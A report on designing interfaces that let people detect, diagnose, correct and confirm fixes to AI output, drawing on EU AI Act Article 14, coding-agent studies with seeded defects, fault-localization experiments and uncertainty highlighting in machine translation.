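# Designing AI review interfaces that let people correct outputs as well as inspect them

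## What a reviewer of AI output has to do

A review interface is the screen on which a person judges an AI system's output and then changes, rejects or approves it. Its users, whom this report calls reviewers, include translators, programmers, radiologists, recruiters and the contractors who grade chatbot answers. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, observe that many deployed systems reduce review to a single step or a nominal approval screen, so the reviewer sees little of the system's behaviour and has little power to change it.

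Suppose a translator is checking a machine translation of a medical abstract from English into Italian. The machine has translated "stroke volume", the amount of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, as *volume dell'ictus*, but *ictus* means a stroke in the brain. The editing program highlights the phrase but offers no glossary, and the translator is not a cardiologist. The phrase is invented, but the working conditions are real. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had professional translators edit highlighted biomedical texts in an editor that deliberately lacked glossaries, and suspected that checking terminology slowed the translators down.

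### Four steps from a doubtful phrase to a sound one

The highlight helps with detection, which means recognising that an output contains an error. A highlight is one kind of flag, which is any mark that part of an output may be wrong. A low confidence score is another. For detection, the translator needs the English source next to the Italian and, in a long document, some indication of where to look. The translator also needs a few simple controls to move between doubtful places, dismiss a mistaken flag, and mark a place that has no flag. Flags are guesses, so they may mark a correct term and miss the worst error on the page.

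Diagnosis means working out what is wrong and what the right content would be. The translator gets stuck here because the highlight doesn't show whether the trouble lies in the word *ictus*, the grammar or the whole phrase, and it doesn't supply the term an Italian cardiologist would use, *gittata sistolica*. Diagnosis usually needs evidence from outside the output, such as a glossary, an earlier translation for the same client or a reference article. Useful controls fetch that evidence, such as a look-up that starts from the selected phrase, a link that opens a source at the right page or, for a programmer, a button that runs a test. The design by Jerry and colleagues for patients' medication instructions sends a text to a reviewer when, for example, it contradicts the structured record of dosage, timing or route of administration. If that record appeared beside the text, the reviewer would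 have the right value as well as the warning. They report no user study, so it is not known whether reviewers do better with their design.

Correcting an output means changing it, or what produced it, to remove the error. Once the translator knows the term, a text box is enough, though the translator also has to change the surrounding articles and adjectives because *volume* is masculine and *gittata* is feminine. Other outputs need other controls, such as a drawing tool that lets a radiologist move the outline of a tumour. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a warehouse system whose AI component decides to reorder goods. Somebody must be able to change the quantity or timing before the order goes out, because a reject button would stop the wrong order without producing the right one.

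The fourth step is confirming that the correction worked. The translator compares the new sentence with the English and searches for other places where the same wrong phrase occurs. For this step, the reviewer needs to see what changed and, if a check exposed the error, to have that check run again. The reviewer also needs an undo control, which Herrmann lists among the basic requirements for any interface through which people intervene in AI. Confirmation is harder when parts of an output depend on one another. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* (2026) deals with food records that AI generates from photographs, where one correction can alter several fields. It proposes summarizing the changed fields and letting people accept some changes and refuse others. With an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps by using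 tools such as a browser or a code editor, the reviewer also has to check that a halted agent has stopped, since attempts to stop one can fail.

Review can fail at any of these steps, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checking in the US food-assistance programme SNAP, models two of these steps separately. AI flags possible payment errors, and a person tries to correct them. The base case assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that the person corrects 80% of those, so 64 of every 100 detectable errors are corrected through flags. The simulation also assumes that one flag in five is false. For every 100 flags, the person therefore corrects 64 errors, checks 20 false alarms, and spends time on 16 real errors without correcting them. The percentages are assumptions, not measurements,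 but the same arithmetic applies to any interface that flags errors for a person to fix.

### Explanations, reliance and effort

A passive explanation describes why the system produced an output, but the reviewer cannot use it to test or change that output. For example, the translator's editor would be giving a passive explanation if it displayed which English words had most influenced *volume dell'ictus*. Information is actionable when it is tied to a specific step the reviewer can take, such as running a test, opening a source or replacing a value. Whether information is actionable depends partly on the other tools available. A highlighted term is actionable if its glossary entry is one click away, but in an editor without a glossary, the highlight mostly just worries the translator.

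Explanations are still useful. Herrmann argues that people can intervene sensibly only if they know where an intervention would apply and what effect it would have. His example is a self-parking car that is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree. The driver can take over, but preventing a repeat depends on knowing whether the camera was dirty, the car has no sensor for that situation, or the software misread good data. An explanation that distinguishes between these causes gives the reviewer part of the diagnosis.

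Over-reliance is accepting an AI output or suggestion that is wrong. It can happen as easily during correction as on first reading, for instance when a translator accepts a wrong replacement term from the editor without checking it. The opposite fault is distrusting and rewriting correct output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, calls the skill of avoiding both "appropriate reliance", which means intervening on erroneous outputs and trusting the system where it functions well. An interface that only makes people more suspicious will reduce over-reliance but may not improve the work, because some of the extra edits will change passages that were right.

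Cognitive load is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s as a paper questionnaire. Its six scales are mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. In NASA's computerised version, people rate each scale after the task on a line with 20 intervals, and the program records a number from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they also pick the one that contributed more to the task's workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the weighted average of the six ratings.

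Suppose the translator gives these answers:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Time pressure | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Own performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The score is 990 divided by 15, which is 66. A plain average of the six ratings would be about 52, because it would count physical demand as heavily as mental demand. The score measures how demanding people found the work, not how well they reviewed, and a translator who notices none of the errors may well report a low workload.

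Some controls probably take more effort to use than others. Herrmann ranks interventions by how much planning they require. In the warehouse, postponing one order takes the least, and changing the order's details takes somewhat more. Changing a rule or a threshold takes more still, because the user has to anticipate the effects. Interventions that affect several interdependent cases take the most. He derived this ranking from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, without an empirical study of his own, so designers can use it only as a first guess about effort.

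### Why people review AI output

Reviewers need to be able to correct AI output as well as inspect it, most plainly for the sake of quality. Sarti and colleagues write that human editing remains a fundamental step in translation where a text needs native fluency and specialised terminology. Reviewers also need this ability because they may be held responsible for the output. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, reports that deployment guidelines commonly require a qualified person to check an output before it takes effect. That person or the organisation may then have to answer for mistakes, but holding somebody responsible makes sense only if the person can act. Herrmann points out that many employees will dare to reject an AI result only when their organisation's practices back such decisions, and an interface cannot guarantee that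 backing.

Companies also review outputs to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people grade or compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. McClune (2026) writes in *AI's human in the loop means you* that OpenAI relies on hundreds of contractors who read real users' prompts and grade the answers. When a grader misses a false statement, the grade shapes the model's later answers too. McClune also cites a report that several of these contractors lost their jobs for having AI do the grading.

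The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts this rule, which is most naturally read as requiring a person to take part in the decision, with the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight. On this account, a person who monitors a system properly and can step in may protect people better than one who approves every decision with little scrutiny.

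### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes uses such as recruitment and products such as certain medical devices. Its first paragraph requires providers, the companies that put a system on the market, to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, including through "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

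The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate. In the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the list comes to this:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
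- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

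Compared with the four steps, the list covers detecting and discarding a bad output well, but covers diagnosing the error and producing a good output less fully. Disregarding, overriding and reversing an output all keep it from taking effect, and a provider could arguably satisfy that point with a screen that gives the overseer no way to find out what the output should have been. "Address anomalies" may require more, though the article does not specify how. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the article into questions for designers and goes further on this point. One of its questions is whether overseers can adjust outputs by hand, for example by correcting document-parsing errors or changing a ranking of candidates.

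The duty does not apply yet because an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Under the text of the amendment, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment also gives providers and deployers until 2 August 2030 to comply where public authorities are the intended users. For some regulated products, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, where product law already gives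 equivalent protection.

A legal duty to oversee AI may not be enough on its own. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Ben Green's survey of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people largely cannot perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. A high volume of output makes the problem worse. *Flow-by-Flow* raises the objection that such rules assume reviewers can still scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is.

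### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry that automation weakens the skills needed to oversee it predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of industrial plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that a designer who automates everything possible leaves the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks", often with little thought about how to support them. The operator must step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual, but skill and knowledge of the process fade without use. Similarly, a translator who used to search out every term now handles only the ones the machine got wrong, and so gets less practice at finding terms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, suggesting that continued use may erode the abilities people need to oversee them.

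### The question for design

Review designs can be compared by how many errors reviewers correct, how many they introduce, and how much time and mental effort the review takes. The correction rate is the share of wrong outputs that are right after review, and the damage rate is the share of right outputs that are wrong after review. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a correction rate of 60% fixes 60 of them and leaves 40. A damage rate of 2% adds 18 new errors among the 900 outputs that were right, for a total of 58. *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction* argues for judging burden and output quality together, since people may abandon an accurate procedure if it tires them, and an easy one is of little use if it produces wrong records.

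## Finding the step at which review fails

Suppose three translators each leave the mistranslation *volume dell'ictus* in a finished abstract. The first never noticed it and needed a flag. The second noticed it but couldn't find the correct Italian term, and needed a glossary. The third corrected it in the first paragraph but missed it in the fifth, and needed a search for repeated phrases. A designer who looks only at the finished texts can't tell which tool to build.

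To find the step at which review fails, the designer has to record how far reviewers got with each error. As in the SNAP simulation, the share of errors corrected is the product of the success rates at each step, measured among the errors that reached that step. If reviewers detect half of the errors, diagnose 80% of those and correct 90% of the ones they diagnose, they correct 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 36% of all errors. Raising a step's success rate from *p* to 100% multiplies this share by 1/*p* if the other rates stay the same. In this example, perfect detection would double the share to 72%, while a perfect editing tool would raise it only to 40%.

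### A coding agent whose errors passed the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) made a count of this kind for 36 Python programmers supervising a coding agent. Each participant had the agent write six short functions in sequence. Two were correct. Two contained a blatant error, which made automatic checks fail and brought up a comment exposing the problem. The other two contained a silent defect, which the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had planted all of these defects deliberately (seeded errors), so they knew exactly what a reviewer should find.

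The code had to pass automatic checks before participants could move on, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could reopen the list of requirements, edit the code directly, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The interface therefore already had what a programmer needs to change the code, but it did not indicate that the code contained a silent defect.

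In a task named Billing, the agent had to write a function that calculates what each member owes. The function should add approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. For a member with a $40 charge and a $40 refund, it returned $40 instead of zero. Participants who reran the example supplied with the task, or asked the agent to check its work, would not necessarily have found the error. Testing a cancelled charge, which the requirements mention, would not have revealed it either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. Participants had to test a charge together with a refund or spot the mistake by reading the code. They then had to recognize that $40 was wrong, change the refund logic and run the test again.

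The defect in Billing was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of the 12 people who encountered it fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the defect in Conflicts, where the function was supposed to merge overlapping bookings for a room but also merged back-to-back classes. Participants could expose this defect only with a test in which one class starts at the exact minute another ends.

The researchers had usable outcomes for 71 cases, each of which is one participant working on one silent defect. The last column of this table uses the multiplication rule to show the share of defects that participants would have fixed by this route if nobody had failed at that stage and the other rates had stayed the same.

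| Stage the participant reached | Cases | Share of previous stage | Fixed if nobody failed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% | 40% |
| Checked a risk that arises from the requirements | 40 | 62% | 60% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% | 42% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% | 43% |
| Resolved the defect | 26 | 87% | 42% |

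In six cases, participants relied on the compulsory checks alone. In 23, they added only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five, they had a result that revealed the defect but did not understand it. In four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 defects (39%), including two outside this sequence, at least one of them by reading the code.

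### What better editing or better checks would have gained

The five stage rates multiply to 26/71, or 37%. If every participant who recognised a defect had also fixed it, the result would have been 30/71, or 42%, which is the most that better editing tools could have achieved on this route. If every participant had made a check that could reveal the defect, and the later rates had held, 26 of every 40 cases would have ended in a fix, or 65%. The lack of such checks therefore lowered the fix rate much more than problems with editing did.

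The 65% is probably too high. The people who thought of a relevant check may have been better programmers or had an easier defect, and others might do worse even with a relevant check. Dissanayake and colleagues found that self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But helping people make relevant checks would still be more useful than improving editing, even if the estimate were far too high. In 29 cases, participants failed before making any relevant check. If a relevant check had led to a fix in one-fifth of those, participants would have fixed about six more defects, compared with the four that perfect editing could add.

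The ranking of the stages is specific to this set-up, which used short functions and defects chosen because they slip past basic checks. Participants might have failed more often at the last stage in a large program, where one change can break something elsewhere.

Feedback seems to have helped participants most with interpreting the results of their checks. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, then worked through three more. They resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but of those who had evidence revealing the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. The number of cases with relevant checks rose from 18 to 22, but this difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty. Practice may explain some of the improvement,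 since participants had also become more used to the interface.

### Why asking reviewers is not enough

Asking reviewers how it went would have been easier, but it would not have found the weak step in this study. Participants rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements on a scale from 1 to 5. After missing a silent defect, they gave a 4 or a 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed after they saw the results of the first round, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

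A question about thoroughness worked somewhat better, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher for the one they caught. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although part of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

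The order of the tasks may also have mattered. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the two groups met partly different defects. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a visible failure keeps people alert for a very short time. A trial that presents errors in quick succession would then overestimate how many errors people catch in ordinary work, where most outputs are right.

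### Seeing the faulty line and understanding it

In the coding study, participants failed mostly because they did not think of the right check. The obvious remedy is to point to the faulty line, and software researchers spent decades building tools that do this for code written by people. A typical tool runs a set of tests, records which lines each test executes, and ranks lines as more suspicious if they run in more failing tests and fewer passing ones. The ranked list flags suspicious lines for the programmer.

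Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, divided debugging into finding the faulty statement, understanding the root cause and working out how to change the code. They objected that most evaluations of tools that rank statements by how likely they are to be faulty assumed "perfect bug understanding", meaning that a programmer who looks at the faulty statement in isolation will always detect, understand and correct the fault. If that were true, the rank a tool gives the faulty statement would measure how useful the tool is.

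The researchers tested the assumption that programmers understand a faulty line on sight by asking graduate students to repair two programs. In a version of Tetris, a square block rose up the screen when the player tried to rotate it. NanoXML, which reads XML files, wrongly reported that a closing tag didn't match its opening tag. The researchers logged each click on the ranked list of lines. If the assumption was right, participants should have stopped using the list once they reached the faulty line. Of the ten participants in the main experiment who clicked on that line, one stopped. The others used the tool for another ten minutes on average, and these visits to further lines took up 61% of participants' time.

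Ten people is a small number, and a programmer may have good reasons to keep looking, such as checking whether another line is also wrong. But the questionnaires support the researchers' reading. Participants said that the list pointed them in the right direction, but several wanted to see the runtime values of variables, and many wanted an explanation of why a line was on the list. They tended to use the list to find a place to start and an ordinary debugger to understand what was happening there.

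*Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs* (Smith, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in an eye-tracking study that used no ranked list. The study gave 21 programmers bug reports for three large C programs and asked them to find the lines responsible without running the code. Even participants who failed had looked at the right line, but they did not recognise it, and they either never returned to it or spent less time on it than the successful participants did. A flag on that line would at least have prompted them to look again, but Parnin and Orso's question of whether it would also have helped them see what was wrong remains open.

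Later experiments gave conflicting answers. *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis* (2016) studied 207 participants across 17 debugging tasks and found that a ranking tool tended not to make debugging more efficient. Participants usually only skimmed the lines the tool picked out, and the tool may have slightly weakened their ability to detect faults.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016), in *"Automated Debugging Considered Harmful" Considered Harmful*, objected that these participants were students working on toy programs. They recruited 36 professional developers and gave each four real bugs from a pool of 16 in four open-source projects. One group got a list that ranked the faulty lines in the top five, another got a list that ranked them sixth to tenth, and a third got no list.

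| Help given | Bugs fixed, out of 48 | Average time per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines in places 1–5 | 47 (98%) | 11.4 minutes |
| Faulty lines in places 6–10 | 45 (94%) | 16.4 minutes |
| No list | 37 (77%) | 26.5 minutes |

Despite these large gains, Xia and colleagues agree that a location does not give a programmer perfect understanding. Their recordings suggest how it helped. Nearly all the developers with a list set breakpoints, which pause a program at a chosen line, on the first few suspicious statements, then ran the failing test and looked at the values. In one bug, the code divided a whole number by two and lost the fraction. All three developers without a list failed to fix it, and one explained that the project had so many mathematical operations that he couldn't tell which was at fault. All three with the accurate list fixed it within about 16 minutes, one of them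 after pausing the program at the listed line and seeing a whole number where there should have been a fraction.

So knowing a fault's location can help a skilled reviewer a lot if they have a failing test and a way to look inside the program. The students in the 2011 experiment also had a debugger and a way to reproduce each failure, so tools alone don't explain the different results. But the students had less professional experience and much worse lists, which ranked the faulty line 7th for Tetris and 83rd for NanoXML. Xia and colleagues placed the faulty lines in their lists by hand, so their experiment measures how much an accurate list helps but doesn't show how often a real tool can produce one.

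Many evaluations of fault localization tools count how many statements a developer must inspect before reaching the first faulty one, even when the fault involves several. In *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization*, Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues (2023) found this practice in almost half of the experiments they surveyed for it, from papers published between 2017 and mid-2022. In one of their examples, a program gives the same checksum for two different inputs, and the fix is to delete a three-line conditional statement. A tool gets full credit for pointing to the first line. This and two other common simplifications can make such tools look up to 38% more effective than they are. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI output by judging a highlighter on how well its marks match errors and assuming the reviewer can do the rest.

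### Noticing an error and leaving it

Reviewers sometimes notice an error that still goes uncorrected. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had an AI system score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts first scored the videos without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw each AI score with its rationale, rated how much they agreed with it, and could revise their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones at least two points away from the original, and 26 of these planted errors were valid enough to analyse.

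The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they rated their agreement with the wrong score at 1 or 2 out of 5. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught bigger errors more often, from 29% of those that were two points off to 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own score in only 21% of the 312 ratings that involved a planted error, slightly more than the 17% for sound AI scores. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a faulty output without changing their own rating.

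That conclusion needs care, because the experts had settled on their own scores before they saw the AI's. An expert who had given a video a 4 and then saw a planted 1 was right to keep the 4, so a low revision rate can mean good judgement as easily as failure to act. However, the design lacked a separate control for replacing the AI's score, although experts could register disagreement. If a school used the same screen to decide which videos to show, the wrong score would stay in the system until somebody acted on the disagreement.

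Detection was the larger problem, since the experts missed more than half of the planted errors. Looking more carefully would not have helped them catch some of these. One video on cell division said that DNA is copied in prophase I, when it is copied earlier, in interphase. In the first round, all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI correctly flagged the mistake.

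The Tetris task is a clearer case of people noticing an error without removing it. The fault was a wrong setting for the number of positions a square block can take. Quite a few of the participants who worked without the ranked list left the wrong setting in place and rewrote the rotation code so that the block stopped rising. If they had checked the repair by rotating a block again, it would have appeared to work.

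### From the observed pattern to the missing support

A designer can find the step at which review fails by running a small test before building anything. The test should include realistic outputs seeded with the kinds of errors the system makes, and enough correct outputs to show whether reviewers also make good work worse. For each error, the designer records the last step the reviewer completed. Screen recordings help because the finished text looks the same whether the reviewer never saw the error or saw it and gave up on fixing it.

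When a reviewer misses an error, the designer can offer help one piece at a time, first pointing to the place, then saying what is wrong there, and finally supplying the right content. The first piece of help that leads to a good correction is a strong clue to what the reviewer was missing. Because the designer points only to real errors, while actual flags are sometimes false, this procedure gives an upper limit on how much flags can help.

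| What reviewers do | What they probably lack |
|---|---|
| They never reach the passage, but see the error as soon as someone points to it | Marks on doubtful places, or less to read |
| They read the passage and accept it | Something to compare it with, such as a source or a test |
| They make checks, but of the wrong things | A list of requirements that no check has covered yet |
| They have the revealing result and misread it | The expected result next to the actual one |
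| They know the passage is wrong but can't say what would be right | Reference material, or a colleague who knows the subject |
| They know the right content and don't enter it | A control for replacing it, or the time and authority to do so |
| They correct one instance, or only the symptom | A search for repeats, and checks beyond the case that first failed |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because both end with an uncorrected error, and a designer might add highlights in either case. The programmers in the eye-tracking study, who looked at the faulty line and moved on, belong in the second row. Highlights might bring them back to the line, but they would probably also need a way to test it. In the sixth row, the obstacle may be an organisation that doesn't back employees who reject an AI result, rather than anything in the interface.

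For the coding agent, the third row of the table applies, because most failures came from missing or badly aimed checks. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could explain what a passing check establishes and highlight untested requirements, but they have not tried either idea on users. If such a feature led everybody to make a relevant check, and the rates at later steps stayed the same, about nine of the 71 cases would fail because the check produced no revealing evidence, another nine because the participant misread the evidence, and seven because the repair went wrong. With the remaining failures spread almost evenly, no single remedy would stand out, and the designer would have to measure again before choosing the next one.

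## Marking the places that may be wrong

Some reviewers miss an error only because nothing draws their attention to it, and the natural remedy is to flag the places that may be wrong. Software can flag words in a translation, symbols in a program or the uncertain edge of an organ on a scan. Flags have helped in some of these settings and slowed people down in others, and much of the difference seems to come from how much work each flag takes to deal with.

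### How software chooses what to flag

The easiest signal to get comes from the model that produced the output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token it might write next. Software can flag the low-probability tokens. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) scored each whole word as one minus the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. A word made of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.4.

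An improbable token is often acceptable. When a model names a new variable in a program, many names would work, so any one of them may have a low probability. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and also warns that models can be confidently wrong. Flagging improbable tokens therefore misses false statements made of probable words.

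Software can instead look for variation across repeated runs. Sarti and colleagues ran a translation model ten times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and flagged the words whose log-probabilities varied most. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, trained ten versions of a model that outlines the prostate on MRI scans, each on a different nine-tenths of the training data. Each version estimated the probability that each point in a scan lay inside the prostate, and the uncertainty score was the standard deviation of the ten estimates. The score is close to zero where the versions agree and about 0.5 where half of them place a point firmly inside the prostate and half firmly outside. It can also be low where the versions are wrong, because versions trained on nearly the same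 data can make the same mistake.

A third approach is to learn from what people have marked or changed. XCOMET, a model that evaluates translations, learned from texts in which people had marked the errors, and it predicts which phrases are wrong and how serious each error is. Vasconcelos and colleagues used edits instead. They had six programmers correct AI-written code for each task, and flagged every token that at least four of the six had changed. They acknowledge that this method misses errors people routinely overlook, because nobody edits them.

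Developers can also ask a language model how confident it is in its whole answer or in each step of its reasoning. This is easy, but models often report high confidence in wrong answers.

### How much to mark

Most of these methods produce a score, so the designer has to choose a threshold above which the interface shows a flag. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. As errors become rarer, a smaller share of flags will be right unless the flagger also improves. Suppose a flagger marks 90% of wrong words and 5% of right ones. In a 1,000-word text with 20 wrong words, it marks 18 of them along with 49 right words, so about 27% of its flags are right. If a better translation model leaves only 5 wrong words, the same flagger marks four or five of them and about 50 right words, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

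In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested how good marks have to be, though their participants were classifying documents rather than looking for errors. Crowd workers decided, for example, whether a product review was about a book, and highlights pointed to text that might settle the question. The researchers set the share of documents with useful highlights at none, a third, two-thirds or all.

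Good highlights saved time. For the product reviews, the median decision time fell from 15.6 seconds without highlights to 9.5 seconds when all the highlights were useful. In a more demanding task, with six research abstracts on a page and useful highlights on 83% of them, the median fell by 44%. But highlights never made individual workers significantly more accurate, and poor ones could make them less accurate. On the reviews, workers did worst when a third of the documents had useful highlights. They were significantly less accurate than even the workers whose highlights were never useful. Ramírez and colleagues suspect that people learn to ignore highlights that are always bad, but keep paying attention to highlights that are sometimes good and are then misled by the bad ones.

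Highlighting helped mainly when at least two-thirds of the documents had useful highlights, and the algorithms tested produced them for between 18% and 62% of documents. Those algorithms are long out of date, but because errors are rare in good output, the share of useful flags will probably often fall below two-thirds there as well.

The size of the unit that gets marked matters in less obvious ways. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words. Everyone could open the links in the answers or search the web.

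Shading on words raised agreement with the AI to 73% of cases, compared with 67% in the group without scores. The diagram had no significant effect on agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. No display improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the groups. So detailed uncertainty information can lead people to check less instead of more. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of granularity, though, because the word scores came from token probabilities and the other two from the model's own statements of confidence, and each level had its own visual design.

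The programmers Vasconcelos and colleagues interviewed had little use for one score covering a whole output, because code rated 90% still needs debugging and the score doesn't show where. They also disliked exact percentages on single tokens. Several preferred darker shading for greater doubt, some wanted marks on whole lines or blocks, and some asked for a slider to set the threshold themselves.

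Severity labels are meant to help people decide what to look at first. For one set of highlights, Sarti and colleagues had three professionals edit each translation and called a passage a minor error if two of them had changed it and a major error if all three had. These labels measure agreement among the translators, who may well all correct a misplaced comma but disagree about a subtle mistranslation that matters much more.

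### Professional translators with four kinds of highlighting

The same researchers ran the most thorough test of flags in professional work, with 42 translators. Six made the edits used to create the human-made highlights, 24 did the main editing task, and 12 judged the results. Half worked from English into Italian and half into Dutch, on biomedical abstracts and social media posts.

The researchers used a warm-up task to sort the 24 editors into faster, average and slower groups. They then assigned one person from each speed group and language to each of four conditions: no highlights, human-made highlights, highlights from XCOMET, or highlights based on variation across repeated runs. The human-made highlights were meant as a best case, close to what a very good flagger might one day produce. Afterwards, everyone edited a few more texts without highlights.

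This table shows how the highlights matched what the editors changed, measured in characters.

| Highlights | Highlighted text that editors changed (Italian / Dutch) | Changes that fell inside highlights (Italian / Dutch) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-made | 37% / 26% | 45% / 53% |
| XCOMET | 28% / 24% | 22% / 33% |
| Variation across runs | 25% / 20% | 21% / 36% |

The first column makes the highlights look worse than they were because an editor may fix a highlighted word by changing only its ending. Even so, about half or more of the changes fell outside the highlights in every condition. The two automatic methods did not differ significantly, although only XCOMET needed training on human error marks.

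Some of the overlap arose because highlighting text made editors more likely to change it. Dutch editors who saw the human-made highlights were 4.3 times as likely to change highlighted text as other text. Those who worked without highlights were still 2.6 times as likely to change the same passages as other text, so the highlights also marked passages that editors would have changed anyway.

The highlights affected Italian and Dutch editors differently. Italian editors changed 5% of the text without highlights and 12–16% with them, while Dutch editors changed 14% without and 9–11% with them. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors played a part. But only three people per language worked without highlights, so a few editors who made unusually few or many changes could also have produced much of this difference.

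No kind of highlighting made editors systematically faster. Individual speed mattered more, and editors who had been fast in the warm-up stayed fast. The effect of highlights also depended on the text. Compared with their own speed without highlights, two-thirds of the editors who had them were up to twice as slow on biomedical texts, and two-thirds were up to three times as fast on social media posts. These ratios are rough because the texts without highlights were different ones and included only 257 words of biomedical writing.

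The quality results were slightly better. Editing greatly improved the translations in every condition, and the judges' overall scores hardly differed between conditions. But the researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, such as turning "no significant differences" into "significant differences" or replacing the name of one enzyme with another. Editors with highlights changed 16–20% more of these than editors without. Even so, most editors who had highlights said they hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and several called them a distraction. Those with human-made highlights were hardly more positive, although one found that they made editing faster and easier.

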